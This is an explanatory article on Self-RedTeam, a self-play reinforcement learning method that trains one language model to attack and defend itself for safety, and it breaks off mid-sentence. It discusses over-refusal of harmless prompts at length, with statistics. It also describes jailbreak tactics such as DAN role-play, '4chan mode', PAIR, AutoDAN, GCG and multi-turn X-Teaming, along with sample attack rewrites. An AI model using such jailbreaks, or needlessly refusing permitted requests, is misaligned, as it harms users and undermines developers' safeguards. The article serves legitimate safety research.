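# Self-RedTeam: training one language model to attack and defend itself

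## What problem was Self-RedTeam built to solve?

Self-RedTeam is a method for making a chat model safer by training it against itself. One language model plays both the attacker, which writes prompts that try to draw out harmful answers, and the defender, which answers them. A separate judge model scores each exchange, and training then adjusts the model in both roles at once. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*.

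Developers usually make chat models safe by collecting attacks on a finished model, retraining the model on those attacks, and repeating the process when new ones appear. The authors think this keeps the model permanently behind new attacks.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and nothing in that process separates a recipe for bread from a recipe for explosives. It learns to refuse harmful requests in a later stage of training. One common technique for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic used it. Paid workers tried to make a chatbot misbehave, and at every turn they picked the more harmful of two possible replies. A second model, the preference model, learned from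 these choices to give more harmful replies lower scores. The chatbot then generated replies, the preference model scored them, and training adjusted the chatbot's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make higher-scoring replies more likely.

This sort of training is called reinforcement learning. A model produces an output, receives a number as its reward, and changes so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely. Self-RedTeam also trains this way, but its rewards come from a judge model that labels prompts and answers as harmful, harmless or refusing, so no person has to rate anything during training.

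The judge has to settle a question on which people disagree. Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers to rate how successful each attack in a sample had been at making the chatbot say something bad. Agreement among the three reviewers and the attacker, who also rated the attack, was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point ratings to a yes or no. A model trained against an automatic judge becomes safe by that judge's standard, which some people may not share.

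### Harmful answers and needless refusals

A jailbreak is a prompt worded so that a safety-trained model gives an answer it was trained to withhold. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, describe jailbreaking as a harder form of attack that starts from a request the model already handles safely and rewords it until the safeguard fails. They searched for such rewordings in logs of real conversations with users who had not been told to attack anything. About 16,900 prompts contained some 105,000 instances of jailbreak tactics, which fell into roughly 5,700 clusters. Some users put a content warning before the harmful part, while others presented the harm as a joke or blamed the model in advance for not complying.

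A model that refuses every request will never give a harmful answer, but it will also be useless. Ganguli and colleagues found that their hardest chatbot to attack tended to stay harmless by being evasive. It generated sixteen replies each time and showed only the two that the preference model rated least harmful. They had already trained the preference model to score helpfulness as well as harmlessness, because of what they called a "fundamental tension" between the two.

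Over-refusal, the habit of turning down harmless requests, is often subtle. Liu and colleagues contrast "develop a program that deletes government files" with "develop a program that reads public government files". A model that has only learned to refuse requests containing the words "government files" will correctly refuse the first request but also refuse the harmless second one. Similarly, a model may refuse a long role-play prompt that looks like a jailbreak but asks for nothing harmful.

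So there are really four kinds of prompt to get right, since a request can be harmful or harmless and its wording can be plain or adversarial. Jiang and colleagues built a public training set, WildJailbreak, with all four in it, 262,000 prompts with answers. In their experiments, training on plain prompts alone also helped somewhat against adversarial ones, and the reverse, but the most robust models came from training on both. Self-RedTeam takes its raw material from this set. The 2025 experiments used 26,000 of its plain requests, half of them harmful and half harmless, as seed prompts for the attacker to rewrite. (Liwei Jiang is a first author of both papers.)

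### Attacking a model that stands still

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures before others do. Developers usually hold a model fixed while people or programs search for prompts that break it. They then retrain the model on what the search found, and the new version becomes the next target. Liu and colleagues call this a cat-and-mouse game. They argue that the attacker overfits, becoming very good at beating one particular model that the next round of training replaces, and that the defender learns to handle only attacks that somebody has already found.

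There is good evidence for the complaint about attackers. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, to write questions that would provoke a chatbot built on the same model into offensive replies. Before any further training, Gopher's questions drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. After reinforcement learning against the fixed chatbot, the strongest attacker succeeded more than 40% of the time. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because it had learned that asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible drew offensive replies.

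Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) show the same narrowing in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*. When they trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 54.7% of its prompts were about stealing and 23.1% about killing. They attribute this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure, in this case success against one fixed defender, stops being a good one once somebody optimizes for it.

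An attacker trained against a fixed target can avoid this collapse. Perez and colleagues added a penalty that grew as the attacker's writing diverged from its starting model's. With a heavier penalty, the attacker succeeded less often but asked a wider range of questions. At one setting, its questions were about as varied, and about as hard for the chatbot, as those of paid human attackers. Training the defender as well can also keep attacks varied, but it takes more compute than methods like this penalty.

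This early work has less evidence for the complaint about defenders, but Ganguli and colleagues do report a telling case. Their RLHF chatbot had learned from a preference model trained on thousands of attacks. When they tried it informally, they could still get offensive text by asking it to play a malevolent character, for example by telling it to enter "4chan mode". The data set they released had no attacks of this type. This is one anecdote about one model, and it doesn't show whether an attacker that kept learning would have found the trick any sooner.

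### Red teaming before Self-RedTeam

Earlier red-teaming research moved from human attackers to automated ones, and then from training only the attacker or the defender to training both. In the largest manual effort at the time, Ganguli and colleagues had 324 American crowdworkers make 38,961 attacks on chatbots of three sizes. RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no such trend. Manual work on that scale is expensive, and the attacks were less varied than one might expect from 324 people, since about 50 of them produced some 80% of the attacks. A few of them filled in templates, asking for an insulting term for one group after another, which made sense because they were paid by the task.

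Perez and colleagues had shown a few months earlier that a language model could do the attacking, but they trained only the attacker. At the end of their paper, they suggested training the attacker and target together, as in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces fakes and another learns to spot them. They thought this might make the target much more robust "by repeatedly finding and fixing failures", but did not test it. Self-RedTeam, which came three years later, is built around the same idea.

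Ma and colleagues did train both sides. They treated a conversation of several turns as a game between a red team and a blue team, built a population of attackers with different styles, and aimed for an approximate Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. WildTeaming, in 2024, used a different method to vary its attacks. It gave an off-the-shelf model a harmful request and a handful of tactics mined from real chats, and the model combined them into a new attack. This produced up to 4.6 times as many distinct successful attacks as earlier methods, but the attacking model was not trained on the results.

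Two other projects closely resembled Self-RedTeam. SEAS, in 2024, trained an attacker and a defender in alternating rounds. DuoGuard, which Yihe Deng and colleagues published in 2025, paired an attack generator with a classifier that flags harmful text in several languages, so its defender was not the chat model that writes the answers. Liu and colleagues describe DuoGuard's training as iterative and offline, meaning that the system gathers a batch of examples, trains on the stored batch, and repeats.

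### What the authors claim is new

Liu and colleagues make a narrow claim of novelty for Self-RedTeam. In the 2025 text, they describe it as the first "scalable, end-to-end online" system of its kind to train all of a language model's parameters for safety. In the ICML 2026 abstract, they call it the first "fully online" self-play algorithm that develops attacker and defender together. Given the earlier work, it can hardly be the first to train an attacker and a defender against each other or to treat red teaming as a game, and Ma and colleagues had already claimed the game-theoretic approach. The claim of novelty rests on a combination of three features.

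"Online" means that the model writes attacks and answers during training, and each batch immediately updates the model that wrote it. In a scheme with alternating rounds, each side trains against an opponent that has stopped learning. This is the same problem Self-RedTeam was built to solve, except that it lasts only one round at a time.

In full-parameter training, every number in the model can change. Several earlier projects that trained language models in groups saved memory by compressing the model or by using LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The last feature is a single set of parameters for both roles, whereas Ma and colleagues kept separate red-team and blue-team models. Anything the model learns as an attacker therefore also changes it as a defender, which can help or hurt its defense.

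The claim to be "first" looks defensible for this combination as of June 2025, when the paper appeared. The 2025 text does misdescribe one predecessor. It cites Perez and colleagues as an example of multi-agent training with recurrent neural networks, an older and weaker kind of language model, but they used a large transformer, the kind of network behind today's chat models, and only one of their two models learned. Related systems had appeared by the time the ICML 2026 version came out. Liu and colleagues name AdvGame and WaltzRL, two systems from late 2025 that train two models jointly, as concurrent work.

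### The versions of the paper

Readers may come across two sets of numbers for Self-RedTeam because the paper was revised after it first appeared online in June 2025. Some references to it mention ICML 2025 (the International Conference on Machine Learning), where it was a poster at a workshop, *Multi-Agent Systems in the Era of Foundation Models*, on July 18, 2025. Natasha Jaques, one of the two senior authors, also gave an invited talk at the workshop on self-play for safety and reasoning. The main conference accepted the revised version a year later, for ICML 2026.

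The 2025 experiments centered on an "abliterated" copy of Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, meaning one whose trained tendency to refuse had been removed. The authors wanted a starting point that still followed instructions well but had no safety training left, and they compared the results with Meta's official, safety-trained release. The experiment was clean but rather artificial, because few developers would begin with a model stripped of its safeguards. The authors also listed their reliance on a single model family as a limitation. The ICML 2026 version of *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* covers five models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families, and it reports safety gains for models that had already been through RLHF.

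The headline figure for attack diversity also changed. Liu and colleagues report attacks 21.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender in the workshop abstract, and 17.8% more diverse in the ICML 2026 version. Both figures rely on SBERT, a program that turns a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that researchers can calculate how similar a set of attacks are on average. The two figures cover different sets of models, so the lower one does not by itself show that the effect shrank. Later sections use numbers from the ICML 2026 version unless otherwise noted.

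## How does the game work, and what does its theorem guarantee?

Each round of the game starts with a seed prompt from WildJailbreak. The model plays the attacker and rewrites the prompt, then gets different instructions and answers the rewritten prompt as the defender.

### One round of the game

Each role reasons in writing before it moves, putting the reasoning between one pair of markers and the move between another. The other role receives only the move. The judge doesn't see the reasoning either, which is why it is called the hidden chain of thought. Ordinary chat models don't write in this format by default, so both roles earn an extra reward whenever a program can split their output into the two parts.

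Liu and colleagues show one exchange that began with a seed about exploiting vulnerable people for personal gain. The attacker decided in its hidden reasoning to give the request a specific setting, then asked for a scam aimed at people who had recently lost their jobs. The defender reasoned that real employers don't ask applicants to invest money, and it warned about the scheme instead of helping.

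The attacker also rewrites harmless seeds to make them look suspicious. For example, it turned a question about what led to the rise of the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia into one about which "cryptic prophecy" had triggered the civil war.

Half of the seeds go directly to the defender unchanged, so the defender trains on plain requests as well as disguised ones. In both cases, the judge gives three yes-or-no labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.

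### The rewards

Let Q be 1 if the judge labels the prompt harmful and 0 if it labels it harmless. Let H be 1 for a harmful answer and F be 1 for a refusal, and 0 otherwise. The defender's reward from the game is then the sum of two parts:

harm reward = a × (1 − 2H)

refusal reward = b × (1 − 2|Q − F|)

The defender's harm reward is +a for a harmless answer and −a for a harmful one. Its refusal reward is +b if it refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one, and −b otherwise. The weights a and b are fixed. The attacker receives the negative of the sum of these two rewards, so this part of the game is zero-sum.

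With both weights set to 1, the defender's rewards are as follows. (These weights are only an illustration, not the values used in the experiments.)

| Prompt | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless | 0 | +2 | 0 |

Half of the seeds are harmless because a defender that saw only harmful prompts could earn the highest possible reward, +2, every time by refusing everything. On an even mix of prompts, a defender that always refuses averages 1, one that refuses only the harmful prompts averages 2, and one that always complies averages 0. In *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, a talk on the method, Jaques says the two roles also compete "on this refusal dimension".

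Oddly, in the bottom row of the table, a harmful answer to a harmless prompt earns the same reward as a needless refusal. In general, the harmful answer earns b − a and the refusal earns a − b, so a heavier harm weight lowers the reward for the harmful answer but raises it for the refusal. This may matter little in training, because harmless prompts presumably draw few harmful answers, but it affects how well the theorem fits the real rewards.

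The attacker also gets a reward for keeping the seed's intent and a penalty for changing it. The judge checks whether the rewritten prompt has the same label as the seed, harmful or harmless. Without this reward, the attacker could choose which row of the table applies, because the refusal reward depends on the prompt that the defender sees. For example, if the defender refuses too much, the attacker could turn every harmful seed into a harmless question that looks harmful, and the defender would get little practice with real attacks.

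This check is fairly loose, since it compares only the two labels. The prophecy question passes as harmless even though it is no longer really the question in the seed. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026), a later system with separate attacker and defender models, bases the refusal reward on the seed's label instead. Its attacker can't change the row by rewriting the prompt, but if the rewrite changes the prompt's intent, the defender may lose reward for responding correctly.

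### How the rewards change the model

Liu and colleagues update the model with REINFORCE++, a reinforcement learning algorithm. After a batch of rounds, the algorithm calculates an "advantage" for every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote. Tokens with a positive advantage become more likely, and tokens with a negative advantage become less likely. Proximal policy optimization, a common algorithm for RLHF, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. REINFORCE++ doesn't need this network because it compares each result with the rest of the batch.

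For token t in a text of T tokens, the advantage before this comparison is:

advantage(t) = R − β × [drift(t) + … + drift(T)]

Here R is the role's total reward for the round, including the extra rewards. Drift (KL divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities for a token have moved from the starting model's. The penalty, with β set to 0.01, discourages the model from raising its reward by departing from normal writing. The algorithm also limits how much the model can gain from changing a token's probability in one update.

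The algorithm then normalizes the advantages by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, separately for the attacker and the defender. Liu and colleagues found this "particularly important for achieving good performance". A made-up example suggests why. Suppose the defender is winning, averaging +1.5 while the attacker averages −1.5. An attack that scores 0 is then much better than the attacker's average, and training should encourage it. But the defender makes two moves for each of the attacker's, because half of the seeds skip the attacker. If the algorithm pooled all the moves, the average would be +0.5, and this good attack would count as below average. Two separately trained models would have their own averages anyway, but with a shared model the algorithm has to keep the roles separate.

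These rewards cover safety and format but not the quality of conversation. Liu and colleagues add auxiliary fine-tuning, which recovers much of the conversational ability that the model loses when trained on the game alone. They collected 30,000 prompts, half of them harmless requests from WildJailbreak and half from HelpSteer3, a general-purpose data set. The starting model answered each prompt and then, in a new session, wrote out reasoning that could have led to its answer. Classifiers removed harmful answers and wrongful refusals, which made up under 3% of the results. During self-play, each update combines the game's rewards with ordinary supervised training on these examples, so the model keeps training on its own earlier style.

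### Data and computing power

The 26,000 seeds fall into four equal groups: harmful and harmless requests for the attacker to rewrite, and harmful and harmless requests that go straight to the defender. The judge is WildGuard-7B, an open safety classifier with seven billion parameters. Liu and colleagues scheduled 300 training steps but stopped at 200. Each experiment took about two to four hours on four Nvidia H200 chips, which also ran the judge.

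Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training only the defender on a fixed set of prompts, because the attacker's moves add 50% more training examples. This is a modest increase for a method in which both sides learn. Training the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 took 2 hours 43 minutes with self-play and 1 hour 51 minutes with defender-only training. For a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the times were 2 hours 14 minutes and 1 hour 33 minutes. With auxiliary fine-tuning, the difference disappeared for Llama and shrank to about 15% for Qwen.

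### Theorem 1 and its proof

Liu and colleagues justify the design with a theorem about a simpler game. The attacker can send any prompt, the defender answers, and the judge scores the exchange between −1 and 1. An unsafe answer scores −1, a safe answer scores 0 or more, and a refusal scores 0. The defender's goal is a high average score, and the attacker's is a low one.

Theorem 1 concerns a Nash equilibrium of this game, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. It states that the defender's answer to every possible prompt then scores at least 0, which means that the answer is safe. The proof is by contradiction:

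1. Suppose that the players are at equilibrium but some prompt, X, still draws an unsafe answer.
2. The attacker could send X every time and bring the average score down to −1. Since no change can help the attacker at equilibrium, the average must already be −1.
3. The defender could then refuse everything and raise the average to 0. But no change should help the defender either, so the players were not at equilibrium after all.

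The argument is valid for a defender that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Jaques describes the game as "at least pointing us in the right direction to a provably safe model". That is fair, because the theorem depends on several conditions that real training may not meet. The objections below come from working through the definitions, except where a paper is named.

### Safe by the judge's standard, and possibly useless

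"Safe" in the theorem means only that the judge gives a score of at least 0. If WildGuard, the judge, fails to detect some type of harmful answer, an equilibrium defender may still give answers of that type. Self-play won't correct this, because the attacker gets no reward for eliciting harmful answers that the judge doesn't detect.

The theorem also assumes that refusing always scores 0 and that unsafe answers always score below 0. The actual rewards fit these assumptions only loosely. If the refusal weight is larger than the harm weight, refusing a harmless prompt earns a negative reward, so always refusing is no longer the safe fallback in step 3. If the weights are equal, a harmful answer to a harmless prompt earns 0, so a reward of at least 0 no longer means that an answer is safe. The proof applies directly to the actual rewards only if the harm weight is larger than the refusal weight.

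Even when its conditions hold, the theorem permits a useless defender that refuses every prompt. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, show that always refusing can be an equilibrium of the simple game. Suppose the attacker sends only harmful prompts for which no answer can score above 0. The defender can't improve on refusing, and the attacker can't push a refusing defender's score below 0, so neither has a reason to change. Refusing harmful prompts and answering all others perfectly can also be an equilibrium, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one over the other. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) extends the result about refusal to a game played over a sequence of interactions, again with rewards that count only safety on malicious requests.

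This objection applies to the theorem but not to the rewards used in training. With both weights at 1, a defender that always refuses gets +2 on harmful prompts but 0 on harmless ones. The attacker would do better by sending only harmless prompts, and the defender would then do better by answering them. Always refusing is therefore not an equilibrium of the actual game, as long as the attacker can send harmless prompts and the defender can answer them safely.

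### Defenders that sample their answers

A language model usually picks its words at random according to their probabilities, so it can answer the same prompt differently each time. For such a defender, the proof shows only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0, as Wen and colleagues note in a footnote, so individual answers can still score below 0.

Suppose there are only two prompts. On the first, the best possible score is 0, for a refusal. On the second, a helpful answer scores +1 and an unsafe one scores −1. The defender always refuses the first prompt. It answers the second helpfully three-quarters of the time and unsafely the rest of the time, so its average score on that prompt is +0.5.

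The attacker always sends the first prompt, which keeps the defender's score at 0. Switching to the second prompt would raise the defender's score to 0.5, so the attacker has no reason to switch. The defender can't score above 0 on the first prompt, and improving its answers to the second would gain it nothing because the attacker never sends it. This is a Nash equilibrium, yet anyone who sends the second prompt has a one in four chance of getting an unsafe answer. The same argument works for any chance of an unsafe answer up to one in two.

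Unsafe answers like these can occur only on prompts that the equilibrium attacker never sends. Wen and colleagues rule them out by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those never sent. Every answer it might give is then at least as good as a refusal, and so is safe. This stronger guarantee depends on a stronger assumption, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that finding such an equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for large language models.

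### Assuming that a perfect defender exists

One can prove a much stronger result than Theorem 1 for the actual rewards. Suppose both weights are 1 and some defender policy earns the maximum reward, +2, on every prompt. This policy refuses every harmful prompt and gives a harmless answer to every other prompt.

At equilibrium, the defender can't gain by switching to this perfect policy, so it must already average +2. The attacker can't gain by sending any one prompt repeatedly, so the defender must average +2 on each prompt separately. No answer can earn more than +2, so every answer the defender might sample must earn exactly +2. By the judge's standard, none of these answers is unsafe or a needless refusal.

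This strong result is easy to prove because it depends on a strong assumption, that a perfect policy is available to the model. If any available policy guarantees a certain reward on every prompt, an equilibrium defender must get at least that much. Always refusing guarantees 0 in the simple game, which gives Theorem 1. A perfect policy guarantees +2 here, so an equilibrium defender must be perfect. The proof therefore assumes that an eight-billion-parameter model can tell every harmful prompt from every harmless one, which is what a developer would want to find out. If the attacker can send even one prompt on which the model can't reach +2, the guarantee gets weaker for all prompts.

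### Reaching equilibrium

The proof assumes the attacker can pick any prompt and send it every time. In practice, the attacker has to start from a seed, keep the seed's intent and stay fairly close to the starting model's way of writing, so it is unlikely to produce the strings of odd characters that break some models. An equilibrium with this limited attacker protects only against the prompts it can produce.

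The theorem also doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium. Players who keep adjusting to each other can cycle, as when one rock-paper-scissors player learns to favor paper, the other switches to scissors, and the first switches to rock. La Malfa and colleagues add that the theorem treats the attacker and defender as separate players who can each change alone, whereas an update to a shared model changes both.

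Liu and colleagues accept part of this in an appendix to the ICML 2026 version. They write that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training will converge to one. The appendix mainly addresses a different problem, which is that the extra rewards for format and for keeping the seed's intent are not zero-sum. Both roles can earn the format reward in the same round, for instance. (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, give up the zero-sum form altogether.)

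The paper addresses this by treating the extra rewards as rules about which strategies the players may use. The attacker must follow the format and remain able to write harmless prompts, and the defender must follow the format and not refuse harmless requests. Within these rules, the players compete only over the harm and refusal rewards, which are zero-sum. Training can't enforce the rules exactly, so it penalizes players for breaking them. As the penalties grow without limit, the game with penalties becomes the game with strict rules. If the penalties are large but finite, the paper argues, the solution of the game with penalties stays within a bounded distance of the strict game's equilibrium.

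This is a reasonable way to connect the theory to the training, but the claim that Theorem 1 then "applies verbatim" is too strong. The proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the new rules forbid. Replacing it with a defender that refuses only harmful prompts and answers harmless ones safely can repair the proof, but the proof then has to assume that the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart, which the original didn't. The reply also omits the drift penalty and the auxiliary fine-tuning, both of which pull the model toward its earlier behavior and possibly away from an equilibrium.

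By the end of training, the defender's answers were harmless in nearly 100% of rounds, which Liu and colleagues cite as evidence that the penalties are strong enough. This rate is expected near an equilibrium, but a defender facing a weak attacker would also reach it.

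## Does the training make models safer without making them refuse too much?

By the end of training, the defender could handle nearly everything its own attacker sent. For a harder test, Liu and colleagues gave five models prompts from outside the game, both before and after training. All five became much safer, and four of them needlessly refused only a few more prompts. But none came close to the guarantee in Theorem 1. Even the best still gave harmful answers to about a fifth of the adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak.

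### The models and the tests

Three of the models are Alibaba's Qwen2.5 chat models, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The other two are Meta's safety-trained release of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the abliterated copy. Unless noted, the results below are for the full method (self-play with auxiliary fine-tuning).

Eleven of the tests are static, meaning they use fixed lists of prompts. Nine of the lists contain harmful requests, some plain and some disguised. The "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompts, for example, tell the model to play a character with no rules. HarmBench, a standard collection, has a plain list and an adversarial one. The adversarial list holds 1,500 attacks from 15 methods, many aimed at older models such as Llama 2 and Vicuna.

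The remaining two lists measure over-refusal. One has harmless WildJailbreak prompts worded to look like jailbreaks. The other, from a test suite called XSTest, has 250 handwritten prompts that sound dangerous but aren't.

A classifier scored only the first 512 tokens of each answer, so an answer that turned harmful after that would have counted as safe.

### Before and after

The table gives the results on WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, harmful and harmless. It also gives scores on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a length limit. (The abliterated model's IFEval scores are from the 2025 version of the paper.)

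| Model | Attack success rate | Benign compliance | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 99.2% → 96.6% | 63.4% → 54.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 74.3% → 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 99.2% → 96.9% | 80.4% → 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% | 77.3% → 69.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 99.1% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 80.6% | 73.8% → 59.2% |

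For the four ordinary models, the gain in safety outweighs the loss in benign compliance. Llama's attack success rate fell by 46 percentage points, while its benign compliance fell by about five. The abliterated model improved most in safety, but after training it refused almost one in five harmless prompts that looked like attacks.

The over-refusal results are better on XSTest. Compliance rose slightly on Llama (92.4% to 94.9%) and the two smaller Qwen models, but fell on the abliterated model (98.8% to 92.0%). So the new refusals by Llama and the smaller Qwen models were mostly of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, rather than simple questions containing an alarming word.

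Liu and colleagues also report cuts in attack success of "up to 95%". This relative figure comes from plain harmful requests, which the models already refused most of the time. On the plain requests in WildGuardTest, a test set from the same project as the judge, Llama's failure rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%, which is a 95% cut but only six percentage points. On WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, where there was much more room to improve, the relative cuts range from 38% to 76%.

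### Attacks that respond to the model

Liu and colleagues also used three adaptive methods, because a fixed list of prompts can't be adjusted when a model refuses. In PAIR, another language model reads the target's answer and rewrites the prompt until the prompt works or the tries run out. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to produce readable jailbreaks, keeping and recombining the ones that do best. X-Teaming spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation so that each question looks innocent by itself.

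On Qwen 14B, PAIR's success rate halved, from 21.8% to 10.8%. X-Teaming's fell only from 76% to 66%, and on Qwen 7B from 88% to 80%. The X-Teaming figures come from 50 harmful behaviors, with ten attack plans for each and three turns per conversation. The improvement is therefore only five behaviors on the larger model and four on the smaller, which could easily be chance. The small effect is unsurprising because the defender never practices on requests split across several turns.

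Wen and colleagues found similar results in outside tests. They ran X-Teaming against the released version of the trained Qwen 7B, and it broke 89.9% of the behaviors, compared with 94.9% before training. This measure counts a behavior as broken if any of the ten plans works. The share of individual plans that worked barely changed, from 50.7% to 50.4%.

Self-RedTeam does better against single-prompt attacks. With GPT-4o as the judge, Wen and colleagues found that PAIR's success on the 7B model dropped from 44.4% to 31.9% and AutoDAN's from 47.8% to 30.3%. Even GCG's success fell from 43.9% to 22.5%, although GCG appends strings of odd characters that Self-RedTeam's attacker would be unlikely to write. AutoDAN-Turbo, a stronger successor to AutoDAN, still succeeded two-thirds of the time. In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) report results for the 14B model under the same kind of test.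 PAIR's success fell from 31.9% to 25.3% and AutoDAN-Turbo's from 79.1% to 56.6%, but GCG's fell only from 44.7% to 35.9%. Both papers present rival methods and use Self-RedTeam as a baseline, so the researchers had little reason to overstate its benefits.

### How much of the gain comes from self-play?

Any reasonable safety training should improve these numbers, so measuring what the game adds requires a comparison with defender-only training that uses the same auxiliary fine-tuning. The defender-only runs apparently trained on WildJailbreak's plain requests, with no attacker to rewrite them.

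Self-play leads to a lower attack success rate on WildJailbreak than defender-only training for all five models. For Qwen 14B, the rate is 37.2% with self-play and 50.5% with defender-only training. The difference is 19 points for the abliterated Llama, 12 for Qwen 3B, 8 for Qwen 7B and under 5 for the ordinary Llama.

Self-play did less well on the other tests. It was safer on eight of the nine harmful lists for Qwen 3B and on seven for the abliterated Llama. For Qwen 7B it was safer on three and slightly worse on five, and for the ordinary Llama it was safer on two and worse on six. With auxiliary fine-tuning, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest were the only adversarial lists on which self-play beat defender-only training for all the models, although Liu and colleagues write that it does so on adversarial prompts generally. On DAN and on HarmBench's adversarial list, defender-only training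 was marginally ahead for both Qwen 7B and Llama.

Most of these losses are under two points, which is too small to mean much because separate training runs of the same method vary considerably. Over eight checkpoints of the abliterated model, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak averaged 24.0%, plus or minus 8.1 points. If the ordinary models vary by a similar amount, self-play and defender-only training perform about equally well on Llama, and we can be confident only in the larger gaps elsewhere.

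Some of self-play's advantage may also come from making the models more cautious in general. The abliterated model answered 80.6% of the harmless prompts that look like attacks after self-play, compared with 89.4% after defender-only training. Qwen 3B, Qwen 7B and the ordinary Llama also answered fewer of these prompts after self-play, but the difference was two points or less. For Qwen 3B, gaining 11.6 points in safety while losing 1.9 in compliance still looks like a real improvement in telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

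Auxiliary fine-tuning, in which the model also trains on its own earlier answers, seems to reduce self-play's advantage over defender-only training. Without it, the gap on Qwen 7B is far wider, with attacks on WildJailbreak succeeding 31.8% of the time after self-play and 59.4% after defender-only training. In that setting, self-play was safer on all nine lists of harmful prompts. So self-play teaches this model something that fixed prompts don't.

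### What it costs in ordinary usefulness

That loss is accepted to preserve conversational quality. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model picks the tested model's answer over one from a GPT-4 model, with a correction for the judge's bias toward long answers. Self-play alone lowered this score from 33.4% to 20.7% for Qwen 7B and from 19.2% to 10.5% for the abliterated Llama. In a separate run, Qwen 7B fell from 35.0% to 14.9%. The abliterated model's answers also shrank to about a quarter of their former length.

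With auxiliary fine-tuning, Qwen 7B recovered fully, to 34.9%. Llama recovered only partly, to 21.4%, compared with 24.7% originally. Every model got worse at following exact instructions, losing about 6 to 15 points on IFEval (see the table). All five models kept their general knowledge, with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, staying within half a point of where they started.

Restoring fluency this way usually makes the model somewhat less safe. On WildJailbreak, auxiliary fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from 31.8% to 48.9% on Qwen 7B and from 14.0% to 21.4% on Llama. But it lowered the rate from 53.6% to 24.0% on the abliterated model, and it isn't clear why.

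### Is the hidden reasoning worth having?

The paper's ablations suggest that much of the lost fluency comes from the reasoning format rather than from self-play itself. Liu and colleagues also trained models by self-play with no hidden chain of thought and no auxiliary fine-tuning. Qwen 7B trained this way scored 31.7% on AlpacaEval and 72.6% on IFEval, both close to the original model's scores. Adding the hidden chain of thought to the same self-play lowered these scores to 20.7% and 65.8%. On Qwen, then, auxiliary fine-tuning mostly repairs damage from the reasoning format.

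Qwen 7B didn't need the format to be safe either. The version trained without it was safer than the full method on eight of the nine lists of harmful prompts. On WildJailbreak, attacks succeeded 37.3% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the full method. The version without the format answered slightly fewer of the harmless prompts that look like attacks, 95.2% compared with 97.9%. For a developer working with this model, the simpler method looks at least as good.

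Hidden reasoning helped keep Llama from refusing too many harmless prompts. Without it, attack success on WildJailbreak fell to 2.4%, but benign compliance also fell, to 52.8%. Self-play with reasoning, also without auxiliary fine-tuning, kept compliance at 85.2%. The version without reasoning still answered 98.5% of XSTest's harmless prompts, so it had not become overcautious in general. It had apparently learned to treat elaborate wording as a sign of an attack, a shortcut that the harmless seeds should prevent. The abliterated Llama showed the same pattern, with benign compliance of only 47.0%.

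Wen and colleagues decided against a reasoning format for their own defender after finding that it hurt general ability in Qwen and Llama models. With Qwen 7B, a version that required the format answered 70.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts, while their standard system answered 94.5%.

### Two other ways to harden a model

Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with two existing defenses that work on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and writing an answer. Latent adversarial training disturbs these activations to provoke bad behavior and trains the model to behave well anyway. Circuit breakers train the model so that its activations are disrupted when it starts to produce something harmful.

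Latent adversarial training was the safest method on nearly every test with harmful prompts. It cut the success rate of DAN attacks on Llama from 54.0% to 1.0%, compared with 21.3% for Self-RedTeam. But the resulting Llama complied with only one in 250 XSTest prompts, and its AlpacaEval score fell to 9.7%. The damage was milder on Qwen 7B, which complied with 55.2% of XSTest prompts and scored 32.2% on AlpacaEval. The same Llama still answered 82.4% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, so a single over-refusal test can give a very wrong impression of a model.

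Circuit breakers had almost no effect on Qwen 7B. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 86.5% with them and 86.4% without. Liu and colleagues call the improvement on Llama modest, which undersells it. Here are some of their own figures:

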